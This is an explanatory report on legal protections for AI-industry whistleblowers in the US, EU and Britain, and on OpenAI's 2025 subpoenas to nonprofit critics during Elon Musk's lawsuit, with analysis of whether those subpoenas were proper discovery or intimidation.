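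The bill would therefore treat reports of dangerous acts much like reports of illegal ones. It would not protect Ines if she went to METR or a journalist. OnLabor nevertheless considers it better than SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while protecting employers' legitimate interests.

The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter showed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still a proposal in August.

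Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but argue that its protection would come too late. It makes an NDA unenforceable against someone who has already spoken, but does nothing about the NDA's effect on someone still deciding whether to speak. They want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and ban the silencing agreement itself. They also want the bill to cover unpaid outside testers and to state that taking away equity counts as retaliation, because a court might treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. They are advocates (Koch runs AIWI), but their point about equity seems right, given that OpenAI threatened equity and not anyone's job, and a one-sentence amendment would settle it.

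A federal law could also weaken protection if it overrode state laws. In December 2025, whistleblower organisations warned in Transparency International U.S.'s *Whistleblower Coalition Letter* (2025) that this would remove protections the states had created for AI staff. The danger now seems smaller. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three major AI safety bills before Congress in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws.

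### Protection in the European Union and Britain

In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and none of them can sign away its protections. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so skipping a safety test could breach the Act.

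The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. If Ines worked in Paris and reported the skipped test to the authorities, and they took no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), she could go public. She could do so at once if she had reasonable grounds to believe there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public. But she would still need a breach of EU law to report, and the directive may be of little use to an employee in San Francisco whose contract is under California law.

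In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The protection is much broader than under SB 53. A worker's disclosure can qualify if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and shows that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

British law also sometimes protects a worker who goes to a journalist. She generally has to believe that what she says is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and have either already raised the matter or had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal then decides whether going to the press was reasonable. Section 43J voids a nondisparagement clause only where it blocks such disclosures, so the lifelong clause at Google DeepMind could still cover an opinion that reveals no danger or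 wrongdoing.

### The "Right to Warn" proposals and their critics

The staff who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 wanted companies to fill the gap themselves. A passage that LawAI quotes gives their reason: ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

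1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise risk-related concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
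4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Parts of this have since become company policy or law. OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement clause, and Anthropic promised not to enforce its own against people who raise safety concerns. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, although the channel doesn't have to reach an independent organisation. No large developer seems to have accepted the fourth principle, which is the most controversial.

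Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly at the time that it would destroy trust inside companies. If product teams thought that safety staff might publish confidential details whenever they felt morally obliged to, the teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. This is a serious objection, since a company can comply with every disclosure rule and still exclude its safety staff from meetings. But it applies to some extent to any whistleblower protection, including protection for reports to a regulator, and few people conclude that staff should have none.

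Another problem is that the decision to publish would rest with whoever was most alarmed. Suppose 50 people know a dangerous technical detail that ought to stay secret, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the public must have it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent

Both numbers are invented, and colleagues who talk to each other don't decide independently. The calculation still shows why good intentions are a weak safeguard when one mistake can release information that nobody can take back. It applies much less to disclosing that managers skipped a test.

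The signatories had a partial answer, since they claimed the freedom to go public only until companies created an adequate anonymous process. But they left it unclear who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee whose concern the board had considered and rejected might sincerely think the process had failed.

LawAI suggests a more cautious design, in which reports go to a government office experienced in handling secrets. That would address most of the objections about trade secrets and security, especially if the office were the only protected route, but Ines would then have no protected alternative if it ignored her. The European rule seems the better compromise, because it gives the authorities a fixed time to act before the law protects a public disclosure. An American version would need to cover serious dangers as well as breaches of law, and could still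 exclude details such as model weights or instructions for making a weapon.

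## OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to its nonprofit critics

A company in a lawsuit can subpoena anyone who might hold relevant documents, including critics who never worked for it. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, most of which had campaigned against its plans to change its corporate structure, and three people who worked for them. It issued the subpoenas in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, filed in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit mission. OpenAI asked about the groups' dealings with Musk, but it also asked some for the names of all their donors and one for everything it had on SB 53, a California bill that lawmakers were still debating.

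### How a subpoena reaches someone outside the case

In a US federal lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. The lawyer takes a form with the court's name on it, fills in the documents wanted, signs it and notifies the other side. A judge can hold a recipient who ignores the subpoena in contempt.

An adult who is not a party to the case must first deliver the subpoena, usually in person, which can be hard. In the same lawsuit, Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a woman who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive. A magistrate judge then let them serve her by FedEx, according to Eslinger's *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (2025).

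Someone who receives a subpoena for documents can comply, object in writing, or file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel the subpoena. Objections are normally due within 14 days, and the recipient then doesn't have to hand over whatever they objected to unless a judge orders it. Often the lawyers on each side negotiate a shorter list of documents.

A written objection works only against demands for documents. Benjamin Mann, a former OpenAI researcher who cofounded Anthropic, had to go to court when the plaintiffs in a different case against OpenAI subpoenaed him to testify. In *Non-Party Benjamin J. Mann's Notice of Motion and Motion to Quash* (2025), his lawyers asked a San Francisco judge to cancel the subpoena or at least limit it.

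The nonprofits had an easier option in principle, which was to send a letter of objection. OpenAI would then have to persuade a judge that it was entitled to the documents. Federal rules require the subpoena form to include the text that explains this right, but the text is in legal language, and a small charity will probably want a lawyer before it refuses.

### What connected the nonprofits to the lawsuit

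A subpoena has to seek something relevant to the case. In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk, which gave it a reason to investigate him as well as defend itself (OpenAI, 2025). According to NDTV's *Musk's Lawyers Ask US Judge To Block OpenAI*, OpenAI's allegations covered Musk's press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets", meaning his $97.4 billion offer for the company that February. The judge ruled in August that Musk had to face the counterclaims. OpenAI says it wanted to find out whether he or another competitor was funding its critics. If Musk had secretly paid charities to attack OpenAI, the payments might have been part of the same alleged campaign.

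*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI by 20 October 2025. Most of them objected to OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit business, which a nonprofit controlled, into a more conventional corporation that could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan, and OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October.

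| Recipient | Criticism of OpenAI | Link to Musk's lawsuit | Date of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Opposed the restructuring; worked on SB 53 | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments | Early August 2025 |
| The Midas Project | Co-released *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report; organised an open letter on the restructuring | None, according to its founder | 19 August 2025 |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked the state attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets | None known | Not public |
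| Ekō | Ran a campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Filed no brief | Not public |
| Future of Life Institute | Called in 2023 for a pause on AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 | None known, though Musk gave it money in 2015 | 2 October 2025 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Took part in *Not For Private Gain*, a campaign against the restructuring | Filed no brief | Not public |
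| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the move to a for-profit model | None known | Not public |

Encode is the only one of the seven with a clear link to the case. It had filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider offers the court a view on a legal question. Filing one doesn't make a group a party to the case, so OpenAI subpoenaed Encode as a non-party.

The recipients vary widely in size. The San Francisco Foundation is a large grantmaker with professional staff. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Encode had three full-time employees. The Midas Project had one, its founder Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and several other small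 groups had also faced complaints from OpenAI.

### Subpoenas to individuals

OpenAI also subpoenaed three people individually: Johnston, Encode's general counsel Nathan Calvin, and Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark. A subpoena to an organisation covers the documents it controls, but one to an individual can reach texts on their own phone, and a judge could hold them personally in contempt for not complying.

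Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner on a Tuesday when a sheriff's deputy came to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates the visit to early August, so it was probably August 5. Calvin was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. The papers addressed to Encode went to its corporate address.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that the company's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that the server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. His account may well be accurate, and it explains why a deputy served the subpoena, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's personal documents as well as Encode's.

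Johnston was travelling in California on the evening of 19 August when his roommate texted him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations, to serve the papers. Johnston eventually received them by email: one 15-page subpoena for him and another for The Midas Project.

Tegmark received his subpoena in August too, but the institute did not receive one until 2 October. Neither OpenAI nor the institute seems to have explained why the dates differ.

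### The nine requests to Nathan Calvin

When the San Francisco Standard first reported on Calvin's case in September, the subpoena seemed to be about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in his bid. Calvin knew the subpoena covered more, but he kept quiet until the governor had signed SB 53 because he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill. On 10 October he wrote on X that OpenAI had asked for his private communications about the bill. Kwon replied by posting all nine requests, so their wording is not in dispute. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* transcribes them.

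Requests 1 to 4 and request 8 covered links to Musk or Meta. OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode (request 1) and any donation, grant, loan or investment from him, including any that were only considered (request 4). Request 8 covered any involvement he had in "An Open Letter to OpenAI", the restructuring letter that Encode and The Midas Project had both worked on.

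Requests 2 and 3 are wider. They cover Encode's coordination and communications with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit. The institute is another nonprofit that works on AI risk, so Encode very likely talked to it about OpenAI. Under request 3, Calvin would have had to produce every such email, even those that had nothing to do with Musk.

Request 9 belongs loosely with this group. It covers everything about Musk's February offer and any other "actual, potential, or contemplated bid" for all or part of OpenAI or its assets. Read literally, it might include an email in which two colleagues wondered whether an investor would buy a stake.

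**All funding sources.** In Request 5, OpenAI asks who had given Encode money, how much and when. The request is not limited to donations above a minimum amount or to donors connected to Musk or a competitor. It takes less work to answer than the others because it calls only for "Documents sufficient to show" this information, so a single complete list of donors would do. That list would also reveal the identities of donors who had expected privacy.

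In request 6, OpenAI asked for all documents and communications about its own governance or organisational structure, and about any change to either. The request does not mention Musk. Encode had campaigned against the restructuring, so it would have had to turn over its drafts, strategy and correspondence with allies.

Request 7 asks for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any about Musk's involvement in Encode's work on the bill. The request is therefore not limited to Musk. Kwon said that asking for "all" documents is standard and that lawyers on each side then narrow the request. Lawyers do often start that way, but request 4 asks only about money from Musk, so OpenAI's lawyers could evidently write a request limited to him.

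Most of the nine requests mention Musk, his companies or his bid, which is why Kwon thought that publishing them would help. A count of requests is a poor guide to how many documents they cover, however. Take five invented items from the files of a small policy group:

- an email from the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI's latest model (request 3);
- a letter from Musk's family office offering a grant (request 4);
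- a receipt for $500 from a retired teacher (request 5, unless a donor list covers it);
- a text to a friend saying that OpenAI's board structure makes no sense (request 6);
- a note to a legislator's aide about the whistleblower section of SB 53 (request 7).

Only the letter from the family office relates to Musk. Calvin says Encode had no documents related to Musk because he had never funded it or spoken to it. If so, almost everything Encode had to give would have come from the requests that weren't limited to him.

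The requests could also cover messages from insiders. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports Calvin's account that OpenAI wanted his communications with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Suppose Ines worked at OpenAI and had texted Calvin that her managers skipped a biology test. None of the nine requests clearly covers that message, but request 7 would cover it if she had added that SB 53 would make skipping the test illegal.

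### What OpenAI asked the other groups

Kwon also posted Johnston's subpoena, partly to show that it does not mention SB 53. It is otherwise much like Calvin's. It includes several requests about links to Musk or Meta, one for all of The Midas Project's funding sources, and one for all documents about OpenAI's governance, structure and possible changes to them. Its request for documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit entity is broader than the request to Calvin about bids.

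The subpoena to The Midas Project left out SB 53, but it asked for everything about OpenAI's structure, which covered much of what Johnston had done that year, including confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's structure was a main subject for the group, while it was one of several for Encode. *The OpenAI Files*, which The Midas Project released with the Tech Oversight Project, is a 50-page account of how OpenAI turned from a nonprofit into a business. The Midas Project's open letter on the restructuring drew more than 10,000 signatures.

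Johnston said that OpenAI had, in effect, asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. The subpoena requests correspondence rather than a list, but anyone who had all the correspondence could easily compile one.

OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for all documents about two other California bills. SB 1047 was an earlier AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, about a year before the request. AB 501 might have stopped OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The reported request was not limited to work LASST had done with Musk. A question about whether they had worked together on SB 1047 would have made some sense, because Musk had publicly supported the bill.

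OpenAI asked the San Francisco Foundation a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and demanded everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance, according to Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer. She told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier to ask about the restructuring, and had told them it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. The Future of Life Institute said only that the subpoenas it received were "quite broad". The requests to Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity are less well documented.

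Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later helped with *Not For Private Gain*, compared the subpoenas he knew of, those to Encode, LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō. He said, as quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI asked all four for every document about its governance and for information about all their funders. Page is a critic of the restructuring, but the two subpoenas that Kwon posted match his description.

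OpenAI's requests about legislation varied by recipient. It asked Encode about SB 53 and LASST about SB 1047 and AB 501, but it did not ask Johnston about SB 53. Someone seems to have chosen the bills for each subpoena rather than sending everyone the same template.

### Objections and what the groups handed over

Encode handed over nothing. It found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. They sent a formal objection, and Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had "not said anything since".

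Kwon's account is compatible with most of this. He said that the lawyers' exchanges had been civil, and that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests. He also complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. But a statement that no documents exist is an answer, and apparently the only one Encode could give about Musk. OpenAI didn't get the material on donors, its own structure or SB 53.

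Johnston also found a lawyer and discussed the subpoenas with other recipients. He learned that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable and that he didn't have to produce everything. Field wrote in October that Johnston had, for now, avoided giving OpenAI everything it wanted, though he may have given it some documents. Johnston wrote in his October posts that he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money (his answer was "man I wish").

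The other five groups have said little publicly about how they responded. Some may have objected, and others may have negotiated a short list of documents or handed over a few harmless ones. The San Francisco Foundation could afford to object, but a smaller group without free lawyers might have found it cheaper to give OpenAI some documents.

OpenAI does not appear to have asked a court to enforce any of the seven subpoenas, though it did so against a bigger opponent, Meta. It subpoenaed Meta in June 2025 over Musk's bid, Meta objected in July, and OpenAI then asked the court to make Meta produce the documents, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI pushes court to force Meta to reveal Musk and xAI talks*. Meta had been a possible partner in the bid, so its files were much more likely than the nonprofits' to contain something useful.

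On 29 August, a magistrate judge troubled by the scope of what OpenAI was seeking blocked further discovery into Musk's bid. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that discovery into both the bid and any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg had to wait. Requests 2, 3 and 9 in Calvin's subpoena dealt partly with those subjects, so OpenAI would have had a hard time enforcing those parts after that date. The ruling may be why OpenAI let Encode's objection stand. OpenAI may also have decided that a court fight with a three-person charity wasn't worth the cost or the bad publicity.

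### After discovery closed

"Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote after Calvin went public on 10 October. Once discovery closes, a party generally can't demand new documents or wait months to enforce an old subpoena, so the demands on the nonprofits had probably lapsed. The close of discovery may not have been as final for everyone, because the report about Musk's FedEx delivery also came out on 10 October.

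The timing of the Future of Life Institute's subpoena is strange. If the institute received it on 2 October and had the usual 14 days to object, that period would have ended on 16 October, about when Kwon was saying that discovery had closed. OpenAI may have served the subpoena at the last minute to beat the deadline, as lawyers sometimes do. But that left very little time for the negotiation that Kwon said normally narrows broad requests.

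In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), and he announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). Even if he wins the appeal, OpenAI would probably need the judge to reopen discovery before it could seek the nonprofits' documents again.

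By early December 2026 there were no public reports of further OpenAI subpoenas to critics. This is only moderate evidence that OpenAI has stopped, because recipients don't have to announce a subpoena, and Calvin waited about two months before he described his in full. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the earlier subpoenas among the reasons charity and foundation leaders were uneasy about OpenAI after the restructuring.

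## Whether the subpoenas were fair discovery or intimidation

No judge ever ruled on OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits, because OpenAI didn't ask one to enforce them. People argued about them mostly on X and in the press, and often judged all the requests together, though some were much easier to justify than others. A question about Elon Musk's money was reasonably connected to his lawsuit, but a demand for everything a group had on SB 53 had almost no connection to it.

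### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI had good reason to be suspicious of Musk. He ran a competitor, had sued the company repeatedly, and had made a bid for it that OpenAI said was meant to hinder its fundraising, according to Fortune (2025). If Musk was running a campaign to damage OpenAI, it was sensible to ask whether he was also paying its other critics.

Encode had also chosen to get involved in the case. Jason Kwon wrote in his October 2025 posts, which thezvi reproduces, that Encode was among the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. In a later post he raised similar concerns about groups that had filed nothing, writing that several had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to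 the restructuring and that some, like The Midas Project, were "suddenly newly formed".

OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary complained that the groups would "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funded them. The Decoder reports that she wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors, which could be worth billions of dollars. She had some reason to ask. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round, and a charity that campaigns against one AI company with money from another's shareholders should probably disclose it. But Anthropic was not a party to Musk's lawsuit, so a link to its investors would matter more to the public than to the court.

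OpenAI could also argue that asking Musk was not enough. His side had said there were few documents about the bid because the discussions were mostly oral, according to Malay Mail (2025). And if Musk had donated to Encode through a fund with an unfamiliar name, Encode might truthfully say it knew of no donation from him. A full list of donors would let OpenAI check for itself, which is probably the best argument for requesting one.

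Kwon defended the breadth of the requests as a normal opening position for negotiation. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation", said that subpoenas "don't assign fault or carry penalties", and argued that a group with nothing relevant could say so.

### The critics' reply

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that recipients said the subpoenas were too broad and looked like legal intimidation. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how any funding the groups received from Musk would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the links seemed so speculative. He thought the approach might be appropriate in a fight between two giants such as X and OpenAI, but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their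 legal fees.

Michael Page, the litigator who became a critic of the restructuring, disputed that the subpoenas were routine. He wrote that nonprofits often file briefs in cases that affect public policy, and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the same case, and Page joked that he expected her to get a subpoena soon. He added that Encode's brief had included funding information. That information may have covered only who paid for the brief, so Kwon's claim that Encode hadn't disclosed all its funding could still be true.

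Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered similar cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this and called the tactics "scorched-earth". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the phrase was "extremely hyperbolic". Ngo has a point, since nobody sued the nonprofits or asked them for damages.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was more worried about the people who had talked to Encode. SB 53 was partly a whistleblower bill, and he thought current and former OpenAI employees had probably spoken to the group about it privately. They would not have wanted OpenAI to read their messages.

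Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the subpoenas on X, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought OpenAI could fight him with the large amount of material already public. He wrote that OpenAI must not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He called the 2024 dispute over nondisparagement the company's most significant crisis, and said the lesson was that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy".

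Achiam's objection to the subpoenas deserves attention because he doesn't habitually criticize his employer. He had opposed the *Right to Warn* proposal that staff should sometimes be free to publish confidential information. But he didn't claim to know why OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, so his post is better evidence of how they looked to a loyal employee than of what the company intended.

### The rules a judge would have applied

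Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by considering how much the material would help resolve the case, who else has it, and whether the cost of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. OpenAI had recently lost a dispute over proportionality in a copyright lawsuit. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025) reports that a judge denied OpenAI a "broad swath of information" from a similar case against Meta because the request was out of proportion to what OpenAI needed.

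Rule 45 adds some protection for subpoena recipients. The issuing lawyer must take reasonable steps to avoid undue burden or expense, and a court can make a lawyer who fails to do so pay the recipient's legal fees. A judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. If the judge orders a non-party to comply despite its objection, the order must protect it from significant expense. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that $20,000 was significant for a women's rights group that wasn't a party to the case. A court might therefore have made OpenAI pay some of the costs Grimmelmann had in mind, though the rule covers the cost of complying more clearly than the cost of refusing.

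The nonprofits' other defence was associational privilege, the First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors and internal discussions. It goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the civil rights organisation from the state and demanded its membership list. The Supreme Court refused to make the NAACP hand it over, because members identified earlier had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence.

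Courts have since applied the privilege to lawsuits between private parties. Fisher (2010), in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, set out the Ninth Circuit's test. Two same-sex couples were challenging Proposition 8, California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, and had asked the official campaign behind it for its communications about the measure, including internal discussions of strategy. The court took two steps:

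1. The group that wants to keep its documents private must show that disclosure would plausibly discourage people from taking part or speaking freely. The Proposition 8 campaign did this with a few statements from its own people. One said he would be less willing to share his views in future. The court thought the evidence lacked detail but accepted it.
2. The side that wants the documents must then show that they are highly relevant to the case, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it can't get the information elsewhere. The court weighs that need against the harm to the group.

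The couples' request met the ordinary standard of Rule 26 but failed this stricter test. Fisher wrote that a promise to keep the documents confidential reduces the harm but doesn't remove it.

The privilege also has limits. *Order Granting In part Plaintiffs Motion to Compel Arizona Republican Party* records that the party invoked it against all 12 requests in a subpoena over the state's voting laws, and the judge still granted part of the other side's motion to compel. Recipients outside California could also have insisted on a court closer to home. For Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, that was Oklahoma, where the federal appeals court has applied a similar privilege between private litigants since 1987.

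A Supreme Court ruling in April 2026 weakened Kwon's argument that a subpoena carries no penalty. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) revived a nonprofit's challenge to a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general, who wanted the names, addresses and employers of most of its donors. According to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026), the justices unanimously held that such a demand burdens the group's rights "not just when a demand is enforced, but when it is made". New Jersey had argued that the group suffered no injury until a court ordered it to comply, which is close to Kwon's argument.

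The decision would not have given Encode a right to sue OpenAI, because it concerned a demand by a state, and it came too late for the 2025 subpoenas. But donors who fear exposure have much the same reason to worry about a demand from a large company as about one from a state.

### Payments from Musk

OpenAI's request for documents about money from Musk would probably have survived a court challenge, at least for Encode. Musk was a party to the case, OpenAI had accused him of a campaign of harassment, and secret payments to OpenAI's critics could have been part of that campaign. Page, who attacked almost everything else about the subpoenas, accepted that OpenAI had a legal right to relevant information about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well-founded. thezvi, who is very hostile to the subpoenas, also called this request "relatively well-scoped".

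A small group could answer the request in an afternoon by checking its accounts and searching its email for Musk's name. The privilege would offer little protection, because the request would expose only one potential donor and his companies. Encode's best objection would be that OpenAI could ask Musk himself. OpenAI could reply that it had already had trouble getting complete records from his side.

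Grimmelmann's doubts about relevance make this less certain. A judge might have wanted some reason to suspect each group before allowing even a narrow question, and OpenAI could have offered little for groups that had filed nothing in the case. But the dispute would have had little point, since Encode and The Midas Project both say Musk never funded them.

### All donors

As written, the request for every donor's name, with the date and amount of each gift, would probably have failed in court. A single list would have answered it at little cost, but nearly all the donors on that list would have no connection to Musk, and any who work at OpenAI, or hope to, have an obvious reason not to want the company to see their names.

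Encode would have needed a few donors or staff to say that disclosure would discourage giving. Nobody suggests that donors to AI policy groups face the violence that NAACP members did, but the Ninth Circuit found a real burden on the Proposition 8 campaigners, who generally didn't face it either. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it needed to know about people who gave $500 as well as those who gave $500,000. The possibility that Musk had used an intermediary would justify asking about large gifts from funds that hide their sources, but it hardly justifies asking about every donor.

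Musk's own company X Corp., which runs the social network X, had recently made a similar demand. It sued the watchdog Media Matters over a report on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts, and demanded information about the group's donors. A Texas judge ordered Media Matters to provide it, but in October 2024 a federal appeals court put that order on hold because the demand was probably disproportionate. Media Matters was the defendant in that case, and courts usually give more protection to people who aren't being sued.

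A judge could also have offered OpenAI a compromise, such as a list of gifts above $50,000 that only its outside lawyers could read. That would have answered O'Leary's question about wealthy backers fairly well while protecting most donors' privacy.

### Everything about SB 53

The weakest request was for all documents about SB 53. Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, while SB 53 is about safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers. If Musk had helped Encode campaign for the bill, that might have been relevant to the counterclaims. The request did mention this possibility, but it also covered every other message about the bill.

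*Perry* counts strongly against OpenAI. The couples in that case were challenging Proposition 8 and wanted a campaign's private messages about it. Those messages plainly had some relevance, but the couples still lost the discovery dispute. The campaign messages OpenAI wanted were less clearly relevant, because they concerned a law that wasn't at issue in its case.

The request was also expensive to answer. In an invented example, a small group has 6,000 emails and texts that mention the bill, and a lawyer who charges $400 an hour can check 50 an hour. The review would take 120 hours and cost $48,000. A judge would be unlikely to find that proportionate when the group says it has never spoken to Musk.

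Some of the documents would have had more protection than others. Later in the Proposition 8 case, two groups that had campaigned against the measure also claimed the privilege before the Ninth Circuit (2010). The ACLU of Northern California, which was involved in that dispute, read the result as protecting private communications between organisations that work together on a political cause. On that reading, Encode could have kept its discussions with allied groups private. An email to a legislator's aide is less clearly protected, because the aide isn't a member of the campaign. OpenAI would still have had to show how the email related to Musk.

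Kwon wrote that the request was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53" and that OpenAI had only offered comments to harmonise the bill with other standards. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI had tried to gut the bill by exempting any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. On either account, OpenAI wanted changes to the bill while Encode was lobbying for it. OpenAI's lobbyists would have found it useful to know which legislators had doubts and what Encode had told them. Fisher noted that courts have recognised this kind of political advantage as a harm of forced disclosure.

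Kwon's point about negotiation is the best defence of the request. Lawyers do ask for too much and settle for less, and a judge would probably have narrowed this subpoena to documents that mentioned Musk rather than punishing anyone for writing it. But Rule 45 requires the lawyer to consider the burden before issuing the subpoena. Negotiation also requires both sides to respond, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection.

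### The August ruling on Musk's bid

Calvin pointed out that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for its behaviour in discovery "more broadly". The judge's criticism, however, concerned OpenAI's attempts to investigate Musk's bid and Meta's possible part in it.

The judge had at first allowed some discovery into the bid. OpenAI then told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg about financing the bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent. OpenAI wanted to question Musk, his co-bidders and a representative of his AI company, xAI. Musk's lawyers replied that he and xAI had already provided documents, and that the rest was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI's lawyers said their requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years".

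The judge was not persuaded, and reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening", a phrase Field quotes. Koenig reports that further discovery into the bid and any involvement by Meta had to wait.

The judge did not decide whether OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits were lawful, but the ruling is some evidence that OpenAI was asking for too much in this case, even from opponents that could easily afford lawyers. The ruling might also have affected a later fight over the nonprofits' funding, because OpenAI's counterclaims rested partly on Musk's bid. A judge who wanted questions about the bid to wait might have wanted questions about Musk's supposed allies to wait too.

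### Motive and effect

A subpoena can frighten people even if nobody meant it to. In *NAACP v. Alabama*, the Supreme Court recognised that official action may restrict people's freedom to associate "even though unintended", so a group that claims the privilege doesn't have to prove that its opponent acted in bad faith. Motive matters more for judging OpenAI's conduct, and it can also affect penalties, because a lawyer who signs a discovery request certifies that its purpose is not to harass.

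No internal message has become public saying that the subpoenas were meant to keep the groups busy while the attorneys general reviewed the restructuring. Such a message would be the clearest proof of intent. Evidence that OpenAI's lobbyists chose the recipients or expected to see the answers would also suggest intent, but none has become public either.

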